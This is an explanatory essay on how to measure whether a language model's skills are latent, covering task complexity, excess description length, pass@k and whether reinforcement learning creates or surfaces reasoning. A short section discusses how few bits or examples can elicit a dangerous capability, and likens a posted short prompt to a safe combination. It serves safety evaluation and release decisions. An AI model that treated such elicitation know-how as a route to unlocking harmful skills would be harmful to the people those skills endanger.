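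These results fit a mathematical limit called the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved for learning from examples in the 1990s. Suppose a task assigns yes or no to each of the eight strings of three binary digits. A learner sees the correct answers for five strings and has to guess the other three. There are 2³ = 8 ways to fill in the missing answers, and any guess for one of those strings is right in four of them. Averaged over all possible tasks, every learner therefore gets half of the unseen strings right, even one that always guesses the opposite of what the examples suggest.

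Most possible tasks are arbitrary tables with no pattern, but people want learners for the few that have one, so the theorem doesn't make machine learning pointless. A learner can do better than chance on patterned tasks by expecting certain patterns, but it then has to do worse than chance, on average, on the tasks that don't fit them.

An example shows how this affects the number of examples a learner needs. Consider strings of eight binary digits, of which there are 256. One kind of task picks some of the eight positions and asks whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd. A learner that expects this kind of rule, but doesn't know which positions count, can find out with eight examples that each contain a single 1. The table gives its average accuracy on all 256 strings, both for tasks of this kind and for tasks where every answer is arbitrary:

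| Examples seen | Odd-or-even rule | Arbitrary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 53.1% | 50.8% |
| 6 | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| 7 | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| 8 | 100% | 51.6% |

These two learning curves come from the same learner. It masters odd-or-even rules from eight examples, but no learner can be sure of every answer in an arbitrary table until it has seen all 256.

Trained networks show the same contrast. The transformer trained on scrambled digits starts at about 10% accuracy on any new set of ten shuffled labels, because it can only guess before it sees the first example. After 99 examples, it reaches 73.7% on handwritten digits but only 14.6% on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. It therefore cannot learn to classify every set of images with 50% accuracy from 99 examples.

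What a learner already has in its weights can change how accurate it becomes with a given number of examples. On CIFAR10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, the transformer scored 19.4% when it worked from scrambled pixels. Kirsch and colleagues then passed the images through a network trained on millions of photographs and gave the transformer that network's output instead. Accuracy rose to around 45%. The transformer had about 100 examples in both cases, so the improvement came from the earlier training.

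This makes it possible to test a claim that a skill is latent. A researcher can claim that the model will reach a stated accuracy on a stated set of new tasks from m examples, rather than calling a skill latent because the model can learn it. If the model falls short, the claim is false. The researcher has to say in advance how the examples will be chosen, since this can affect how many are needed. For instance, the odd-or-even learner would need between nine and ten randomly chosen strings on average, rather than eight.

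Counting examples works best when they are all of the same kind. A labelled digit and a pair of translated sentences each count as one example, but the sentences may give the model far more information. A 65,000-token rulebook, as long as the longest context in *CL-bench*, might contain no worked examples and still supply everything the model needs.

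## Measuring how much information must be added

Worked examples, written instructions and changes to a model's weights are hard to compare directly, but researchers can measure all of them in bits. This suggests treating "latent" as a matter of degree, so that a skill is more latent when someone has to add fewer bits to the model to get it.

### What a 1,000-token prompt can select

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.61 bits. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore carries at most 16,610 bits, and there are about 2^16,610 such prompts.

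There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits. A function that answers yes or no to every string can give either answer to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Specifying an arbitrary one takes 1,048,576 bits.

With a fixed deterministic model, each prompt produces at most one of these functions. Prompts of 1,000 tokens can therefore produce no more than one in every 2^1,031,966 of them, and most functions need a prompt of about 63,000 tokens. If we accept 90% accuracy, one prompt can serve for many similar functions, but most functions still need about 33,500 tokens.

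This argument assumes nothing about the model's size, training or decoding method, so it applies even to universal systems. They have a prompt for every one of these functions, but for most functions the prompt must contain about as many bits as a complete list of the answers. The interpreter argument therefore fails once "latent" includes a limit on how much information the prompt can add, because no model can perform every computable skill from prompts of at most 1,000 tokens.

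Nearly all of these functions are arbitrary tables, and counting them doesn't show which of the useful ones a particular model can compute with little added information. One model might test whether a 20-bit number is prime when given only the word "prime", while another needs a complete program, and this difference must come from the weights.

### Task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure that difference. The hypothesis, from a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. This is close to saying that the skills were latent after pre-training, and it has been just as hard to define precisely.

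In their framework, a task T consists of a range of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. The *task complexity* at a score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional version, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program when the program can also use a model's weights, θ. The difference is the information that the model holds about the task at that level of performance:

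I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Without a language model, a program that solves grade-school math problems with 90% accuracy has to process English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. With a good model's weights, the program might need only a few lines of code to load the model and pass on the question. A program that repeats a word is very short with or without the weights. A model may repeat words perfectly, but its weights hold almost no information about the task, because the task requires so little.

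The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is high but C(T_δ | θ) is low. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a cutoff for "low", so they report the trade-off between program length and score.

These definitions also explain why universality adds so little. A program can contain a compressed copy of the weights, so the information a model holds about any task is at most the length of the shortest description of its weights, plus a constant. A short program can generate the 4-gram table that simulates U15,2 from 30 simple rules, so the table holds almost no information about chess. The same is true of a network with random weights, because computers usually draw such weights from a generator that needs only a short starting number. Both can run a chess program, but someone has to supply nearly all of it in the starting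 string or, for the random network's basic rules, in a codebook.

### Three ways to write a short program

Nobody can compute task complexity exactly, since no general method can find the shortest program that does a job. But any program that reaches the target score gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues noticed that supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis had relied on three kinds of evidence, and that each corresponds to a way of writing such programs:

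| Evidence for the hypothesis | What the program contains | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| A few examples are enough for fine-tuning | Compressed training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them before answering |
| Fine-tuning can work with few adjustable weights | A small set of trained weights, called an adapter | Adds them to the frozen model |
| A good prompt can replace fine-tuning | A compressed prompt | Puts it before every question |

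The programs compress their text with the model itself. A token to which the model assigns a probability of 1/8 takes three bits, so predictable text takes far less than 16.61 bits per token. This works well for measuring added information, because text that a model could largely have predicted adds little to what it already contains.

The team measured three open-weight models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo3's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompting programs. If this was one too, 3,704 of its bits were overhead for the script, and the prompt itself needed only about 650.

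This is too little information to teach a model English and arithmetic, so the pre-trained weights probably held most of what the model needed to reach 72%. The two fixed tokens that improved another model's reasoning also carry too little information to teach those skills.

Results on other tasks were similar, though not always as dramatic. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU is another 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a correct translation. To reach their best scores at following instructions such as "use only lowercase", the models needed programs of slightly more than 10⁷ bits (1.25 megabytes), which is still tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pre-training.

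### Random, pre-trained and post-trained weights

The most useful comparison for claims about latency is between the same model at different stages of training. With random weights, the best program that the team found for the smaller Olmo3 scored 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best score was 67.6%. On instruction following, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. (The score with random weights is presumably this high because even gibberish can obey a rule such as "do not use commas".)

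The pre-trained Olmo3 needed about 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach those scores on the math problems and 2.5 × 10⁷ on instruction following. After post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers do before release), lengthening the program beyond about 10⁴ bits made little difference to the score. Post-training could also raise the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on math and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following.

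Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes good performance accessible, while post-training greatly reduces the information needed to access it. Measuring that information gives a clearer picture than asking whether the pre-trained model "had" the skill. The pre-trained model needs a few hundred kilobytes, far less than a random network and far more than the post-trained model.

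The team points out that post-training for both models included training data for GSM8K and for the same kind of instruction-following rules. Some of the information that the pre-trained model had to get from a program may therefore have moved into the post-trained model's weights. If a skill needs little added information after post-training, that is weak evidence that it needed little before.

Some of the upper limits are also very loose. The pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its best math score only with a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, about enough to store all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. The math training data compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits. In principle, a program that contained this data and repeated the fine-tuning could produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

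The framework helps answer some older arguments against the superficial alignment hypothesis. Critics had found that fine-tuning on a few examples often leaves a model well short of its best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a claim about superficiality has to include a target score. Both sides can be right because they have different scores in mind. The larger Olmo3 reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a 151-kilobyte program, and much longer programs did little better, so the remaining points may need far more information.

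Another group of critics counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could show it after training only its final layer. Reasoning tasks failed that test. But when Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried training only the final layer on GSM8K, other methods gave both shorter programs and higher scores. The failure is therefore better evidence about the limits of final-layer training than about the information in the rest of the model.

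### The earlier argument about probes

Researchers who study the internals of language models had already found that measuring the total information in a model can be unhelpful. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb, from a network's internal vectors. If the probe does well, researchers may conclude that the network encodes grammar.

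In 2019, Hewitt and Liang asked how to tell whether the network encoded the grammar or the probe had learned it. They suggested a control task in which each word gets a random label. A probe that can also learn the random labels is good at memorizing, so its success on grammar is weaker evidence that the network encodes it. Many researchers preferred simple probes because they are less able to learn the grammar on their own.

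Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected this approach. If the aim is to find out how much information the vectors contain, they argued, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, because a weaker one will underestimate the amount. They then proved that the answer is known in advance. If a network such as BERT gives different vectors to different sentences, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors S′ of a sentence S therefore contain exactly as much information about its grammar, G, as the sentence does:

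I(G ; S′) = I(G ; S)

The same would be true of a network that had learned nothing, as long as it gave each sentence its own vectors. So the statement "BERT's vectors contain information about grammar" is correct but doesn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. "This universal system has a latent ability to play chess" has the same defect.

The team's experiments also show how information can be present but hard to use. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because they determine which word is at each position. Yet the team's estimates of this information were higher for BERT in only five of 11 languages. In the other six, the probes had too little data to extract it. Pimentel and colleagues recommended studying *ease of extraction* instead of total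 information, but they didn't offer a way to measure that ease.

One measure, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), is the fewest bits Alice needs to send Bob the correct labels for a set of vectors, when both have the vectors but only Alice has the labels. She can use a probe's predictions to compress the labels. The number of bits depends on both how good the probe is and how much effort it takes to get a good one, so the message is short if grammatical labels are easy to read from the vectors.

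### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea to fine-tuning in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They want to distinguish *eliciting* a skill a model already has from *teaching* it a new one. A score before fine-tuning can't do this, because a model with a hidden skill and a model without it may both fail.

Alice and Bob now start with identical copies of a language model and agree on exactly how to train it. Alice has n training examples with their labels, and Bob has the same examples without labels. They go through the examples one at a time:

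1. Alice encodes the next label using the probabilities that the model currently gives to the possible labels. A label with a probability of 1/4 costs two bits.
2. Bob uses his copy of the model to decode it.
3. Both train their copies on the label, so the copies stay identical.

If θ_(i−1) stands for the weights just before example i, and ℓ for the cost of a label in bits, the whole message has the length

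MDL = ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θ_(n−1); x_n, y_n)

Here x is an example and y is its label. Alice and Bob can then keep training on the same examples without sending anything more. Even the final model, θ*, may be uncertain about new examples, and will need an average of L_test(θ*) bits to encode each of their labels. The *excess description length* is what remains after subtracting this for n examples:

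EDL = MDL − n · L_test(θ*)

Excess description length estimates how many bits of information useful for new examples have passed from the training data into the weights. Suppose the labels are 100 fresh coin tosses. Each takes one bit to send, and each new label still takes one bit after training, so the excess description length is 100 − 100 = 0. The model may have memorized every toss, but that doesn't help it predict new ones.

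### Two models with the same score

An example based on two of Donoway and colleagues' toy models shows how the measure separates eliciting from teaching. A developer fine-tunes two models to answer yes-or-no questions about 100 facts with the digit 0 or 1. Each question is about a fact picked at random.

The informed model encodes all the facts but not which digit means yes, and the uninformed model encodes only what the digits mean. Both therefore start at 50% accuracy and reach 100% with enough examples.

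The informed model uses one bit for the first label, which reveals the code. It uses no bits for later labels, so the excess description length is one bit however many examples there are.

For the uninformed model, a label costs one bit whenever its fact is new. With 100 examples, about 63.4 different facts come up on average, so Alice sends 63.4 bits. The final model still has to guess on 36.6% of questions, so 100 new labels would cost 36.6 bits. The excess description length is 63.4 − 36.6 = 26.8 bits. The table gives the averages for other numbers of examples:

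| Examples | Informed model, total bits | Informed model, bits per example | Uninformed model, total bits | Uninformed model, bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 26.8 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.005 | 59.8 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.002 | 96.1 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 100.0 | 0.10 |

Donoway and colleagues expect the same two differences in real models. Eliciting a skill should take few bits in total, and the number of bits per example should fall from the start. Teaching one should take many more bits, and the number per example may rise before it falls, because early examples help little until the model has seen enough of the others.

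The first row shows that a low total can be misleading in small experiments. After ten examples, the uninformed model has absorbed less information than the informed one because it has hardly learned anything yet. A low total is a sign of elicitation only if the model's performance has also improved a lot.

### Experiments on eliciting and teaching

The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports experiments on several families of models and a range of tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. A few bits from a single example were often enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

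If elicitation were defined as any improvement that requires little added information, it would be circular to conclude that elicitation requires little information. Donoway and colleagues avoided this by deliberately teaching models some of the relevant knowledge first, so they knew independently that it was there. According to their summary of the results, teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of eliciting. When they shuffled the labels at random, the excess description length fell almost to zero, as it should.

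*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many weights fine-tuning can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights can store only 3,200 bits, which fits well with the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found.

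The same small amount of training doesn't bring out a skill in every model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on written-out solutions by another model, DeepSeek R1. Training on just 29 solutions gave the version with 32 billion weights much of the reasoning performance the researchers were looking for, while the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion improved little or got worse. So asking whether 29 examples will bring out a skill can distinguish one model from another, which the interpreter argument's sense of "latent" could not do.

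The small versions became better at predicting held-out text even though their reasoning scores barely moved, which also shows a weakness in measuring skills by prediction. Excess description length depends on how well a model predicts labels, so it could count useful bits even when the model hasn't gained the skill researchers care about.

Donoway and colleagues discuss other ways to misread the measure. A model that has to learn a new skill may first learn the required answer format, which takes little information and can look like elicitation. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Rare cases also have little effect on the total. If a rule saves one bit per question but applies to only 1% of questions, learning it improves the average by 0.01 bits. Researchers could therefore miss a dangerous skill that matters on very few inputs unless they test those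 inputs separately.

### Why the number of bits matters for safety

Donoway and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, care whether a skill is latent or must be taught because this affects who might be able to obtain a dangerous one. People with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent skill, whereas having to teach a model the skill is a higher and more predictable barrier. Two models could score the same before fine-tuning and the same after it, but the one that needed 20 examples is a greater risk than the one that needed 20,000.

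Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that developers use task complexity in a similar way when deciding whether to release a model's weights. If I(T_δ ; θ) is low for a dangerous task, the weights don't make the task much easier. Measuring this is better than asking whether any prompt would produce the dangerous behaviour, because it compares what people could do with the model to what they could do without it.

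### Upper limits and simple tasks

Nobody knows how to measure I(T_δ ; θ) for a realistic task. Measuring it requires knowing the length of the shortest program that performs the task without a model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say is difficult even to estimate. Their results therefore concern only the conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ). They assume, reasonably, that solving math problems in English would take a long program without a model.

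The assumption matters because a skill may require little added information just because it is simple. The learner that expected odd-or-even rules could pick up a new one from eight one-bit answers, but that doesn't mean it already contained that particular rule. A low conditional complexity indicates that a skill is easy to add, but determining how much the weights contributed requires comparing that value with the skill's complexity without the model.

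Researchers can find only upper limits on the conditional complexity. A program of 4,358 bits proves that 4,358 bits are enough. If nobody finds a program shorter than a megabyte, the skill may need that much information, or researchers may have missed a shorter program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried and failed to shorten their programs by combining training data with a few adjustable weights, and they don't know whether this means their limits were already close to the true minimum.

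As with claims about prompts, "this skill needs at least a megabyte" is therefore easier to refute than "some program under a kilobyte would bring it out". The counting argument proves that the second claim is false of most functions, but it can't be used to identify a particular useful skill for which the claim is false. To make a claim that can be refuted, a researcher has to specify the method as well as the number of bits. For example, they could claim that a prompt of at most 1,000 bits, written by a stated procedure, will raise a given model's score to 70% on a given test.

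Excess description length avoids some of this difficulty because its definition includes the training procedure. Researchers can calculate it from an ordinary training run and a set of test examples. But a different procedure can give a different answer. If training goes more slowly, the model makes poor predictions for longer and Alice has to send more bits. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because some procedures extract information more efficiently. Still, the number describes a model and a training procedure together, so anyone comparing two models should train them in the same way.

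### Which machine counts the bits

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. By the *invariance theorem*, switching from one universal machine to another changes the complexity of every task by at most a fixed number of bits. That number is roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other.

This is reassuring for very complex tasks, but not for a program of 4,358 bits, because the fixed number could be much larger. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python as their machine and don't count its libraries, some of which contain a lot of code for running language models. They acknowledge that someone could cheat by putting the solution to a task in a library. Someone could even treat the language model as a library. Every program could then use the weights without adding to its length, and the model would appear to hold no information about anything.

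Python is a sensible choice, since people who adapt models already have these libraries, but a figure such as 4,358 bits has no meaning apart from that choice. Comparisons are safer when researchers hold the machine fixed. For example, the drop from 5 × 10⁶ bits before post-training to about 10⁴ after it can't come from Python, because both figures use the same version.

### A short program can be hard to find

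Task complexity also leaves out the data and computation used to find the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the bits in the finished program. Their adapters, for example, are trained on a full dataset, which had 395,000 examples for the math task, but the program contains only the resulting weights.

The 40-digit combination to a safe contains only about 133 bits. Anyone who has it can open the safe in a minute, but someone without it would have to try up to 10⁴⁰ numbers. A short prompt that unlocks a dangerous skill is similar, because once one person has found it and posted it online, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. Until then, the model's safety depends on how hard the prompt is to find, and the prompt's length in bits is a poor guide to that.

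## Success rates and the cost of search

Even after someone finds a short prompt, the model may succeed with it only once in a thousand tries. Researchers can measure both how much searching it took to find the prompt and how often the prompt works, but they have to decide in advance how many tries to allow.

### What a guesser can score

The usual measure of occasional success is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

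pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average, over all the problems, of the chance of getting a problem right at least once in k tries. This score can be misleading when k is large. For example, every answer on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random without reading the problem has a chance p = 0.001 of being right on each try. It has a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 tries, and a 99% chance in about 4,600.

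Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k approaches 1 as k grows for any success rate above zero. On a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, the model they started from reached 100% within 8,192 tries. Random guessing among those values would need only 136 tries per problem to reach 99%.

A model that samples from its whole vocabulary could eventually produce any text by luck, so saying that it would succeed within some number of tries is almost as uninformative as saying that it would succeed with some prompt. For this reason, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 tries.

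### Does reinforcement learning create skills or surface them?

The choice of k matters in a dispute about how models learn to reason. Developers often improve a model's mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning in which a program checks each final answer. In GRPO, a common method, the model tries each problem several times, and training makes the attempts scoring above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

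Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. They tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, both before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems with one try at each, but the base models (the versions before this training) caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 tries.

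Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways to reason. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written-out solutions. A distilled model solved many more problems than its base model at every number of tries.

Guessing doesn't explain all of these results. The pattern was the same in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. The team also read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 grade-school problems from GSM8K that it had solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning.

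Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison on 120 AIME problems with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The table adds a uniform guesser, whose scores follow from the formula above:

| Tries per problem | Uniform guesser | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 43.3% | 51.9% |
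| 256 | 22.6% | 61.6% | 61.4% |

The base model clearly does more than guess, but luck could explain some of its progress at the bottom of the table. At 1,024 tries, which some studies use, the guesser would reach 64%, more than either model scored with 256 tries.

Small studies need particular care. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an experiment that cost about three dollars, in which reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls the result decisive, but the pass@64 scores would match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the whole drop may come from one problem.

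### Counting only sound or reliable answers

One reply to Yue and colleagues is to ignore correct answers that follow from bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had another language model judge the reasoning several times, and counted a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to 1,024 tries on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

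This is good evidence that large-k scores on AIME overstate the base model's ability, though it relies on a judge with only 8 billion weights. The team checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand. The evidence also fits with what Yue and colleagues found when they read solutions to a few dozen problems: the base model *can* reason soundly on most of the problems it solves. A trained model could still do so on more problems.

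Dragoi and colleagues instead set a minimum success rate. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its tries. Suppose one model solves each problem on half its tries, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model covers every problem at τ = 0.4 but none at τ = 0.8, while the second covers half at both thresholds.

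They applied this to five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the ones in training:

| | Solved on at least 20% of tries | Solved on at least 80% of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After GRPO | 22.7% | 12.0% |

On the probability problems, the untrained model was well ahead when a success rate below 1% counted as solving a problem, but its coverage dropped sharply when the threshold was 2.5%. Which model can solve more problems therefore depends on the success rate we require.

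### Better answers without training

Another limitation of pass@k is that someone has to recognize the correct answer among the k samples. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) avoided this by getting a base model to produce a single, better answer without extra training or checking of answers.

Their method samples whole responses in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a response x and α = 4. This favours responses with high overall probability, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose that opening A leads to a single response with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each. With α = 4, a token-by-token method gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so it usually picks B. The whole-response method gives A the same weight but B only 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so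 it usually picks A.

Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible response, so the method approximates them. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and uses the two versions' probabilities to decide whether to keep the new one. These are the scores for a 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
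|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

The result is stronger evidence for skills in the base model than a high pass@256, because the sampler produces a single answer without feedback on whether it is correct. But most of the gain in mathematics comes from lowering the temperature alone. The sampler also generated about 8.84 times as many tokens per answer, though *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a method that is 7 to 40 times faster.

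Zhang and colleagues found that the sampler helped on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. They also let the trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed, while the base model wrote everything else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet this recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in pass@1. Just forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%.

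It is fair to call 4% of the tokens "a few decisions", but in responses averaging 6,217 tokens, that is about 250 tokens per response. The trained model also chose them to suit the particular problem, so no fixed prompt could contain them. The opening word is a better example of a skill that needs almost no help to appear. It raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2% on problems where repeated runs of the base model scored between about 8.2% and 10.3%.

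### Problems that the base model never solved

Other researchers replied that Yue and colleagues had studied training runs that were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for longer and on more varied tasks, and report that the trained models beat their base models across a wide range of k, including on problems where the base model failed no matter how many tries it had. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance eventually stalled or got worse.

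If a model fails all of n independent tries, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n. But no experiment can show that the model would fail however many times it tried.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "replace dff with b". They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time takes too many tokens, so the model has to merge steps. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can replace "bae" with "a" directly. The earlier training contained no examples of merged steps.

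Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries per problem, so its average success rate there was probably below 1 in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 tries, although it had trained only on the three easier levels.

The team found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, which they taught to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 harder circuits within 16 tries, though it had rarely solved any within 1,024 tries before. It also learned one type of merged step that its training had never required, and applied that step correctly to seven of nine circuits.

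These results count against the view that reinforcement learning only brings out complete solutions the model already had. A success rate below 1 in 11,000 is lower than random guessing would achieve on AIME problems, so sampling gives no reason to say the model already had the skill. But the base model did contribute the individual steps. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the earlier training so that these steps rarely followed one another, merged steps never became common.

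What a model can already do also affects what it can learn from rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why. GRPO scores attempt i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for all attempts at that problem, and σ is their standard deviation (in practice with a tiny number added, to avoid dividing by zero). If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, this happens more than 99% of the time.

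Cai and colleagues fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then use reinforcement learning, and repeat this three times. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions added something the models' own attempts had not.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as having a skill. If a 1-in-20 success rate counts, then in many cases training only surfaced a skill the model already had. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, training fixed 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong when it always picked its top token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples, and was right on 23.5% of single tries. Merged rewriting steps are a very different case, though both cases can occur with the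 same training method.

### A million steps without a mistake

A model may do one step of a task reliably and still fail at the whole task. If it gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 99.9% | 37% | effectively 0 |
| 99.99% | 90% | effectively 0 |
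| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |

Universal computation requires very long runs. If a commercial service returned one wrong reply in every thousand, Schuurmans's simulated machine would usually go wrong within about its first thousand steps. Longer programs would nearly always fail, so having a prompt for every program would be of little use.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured execution separately from planning and knowledge. The prompt contains a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model receives some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. It never has to decide what to do next. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect at the start.

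Models became more likely to make new mistakes when the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, which violates the formula's assumption that mistakes are independent. Reasoning before each answer fixed this, but making the models larger did not. GPT-5, which reasons in this way, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single response.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive language model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every move correctly.

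The surrounding program handled much of the task. The prompt stated the rule for choosing each move, and the program gave the model only the current position and the previous move, so old mistakes couldn't influence new ones. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, and queried the model repeatedly for each move until one answer led by three votes.

The voting is what makes a million steps possible. Suppose that the model gets 0.2% of moves wrong, always in the same way, and that its mistakes are independent. The correct move then reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

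pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect run | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | effectively 0 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 99.2% | 3.2 million |

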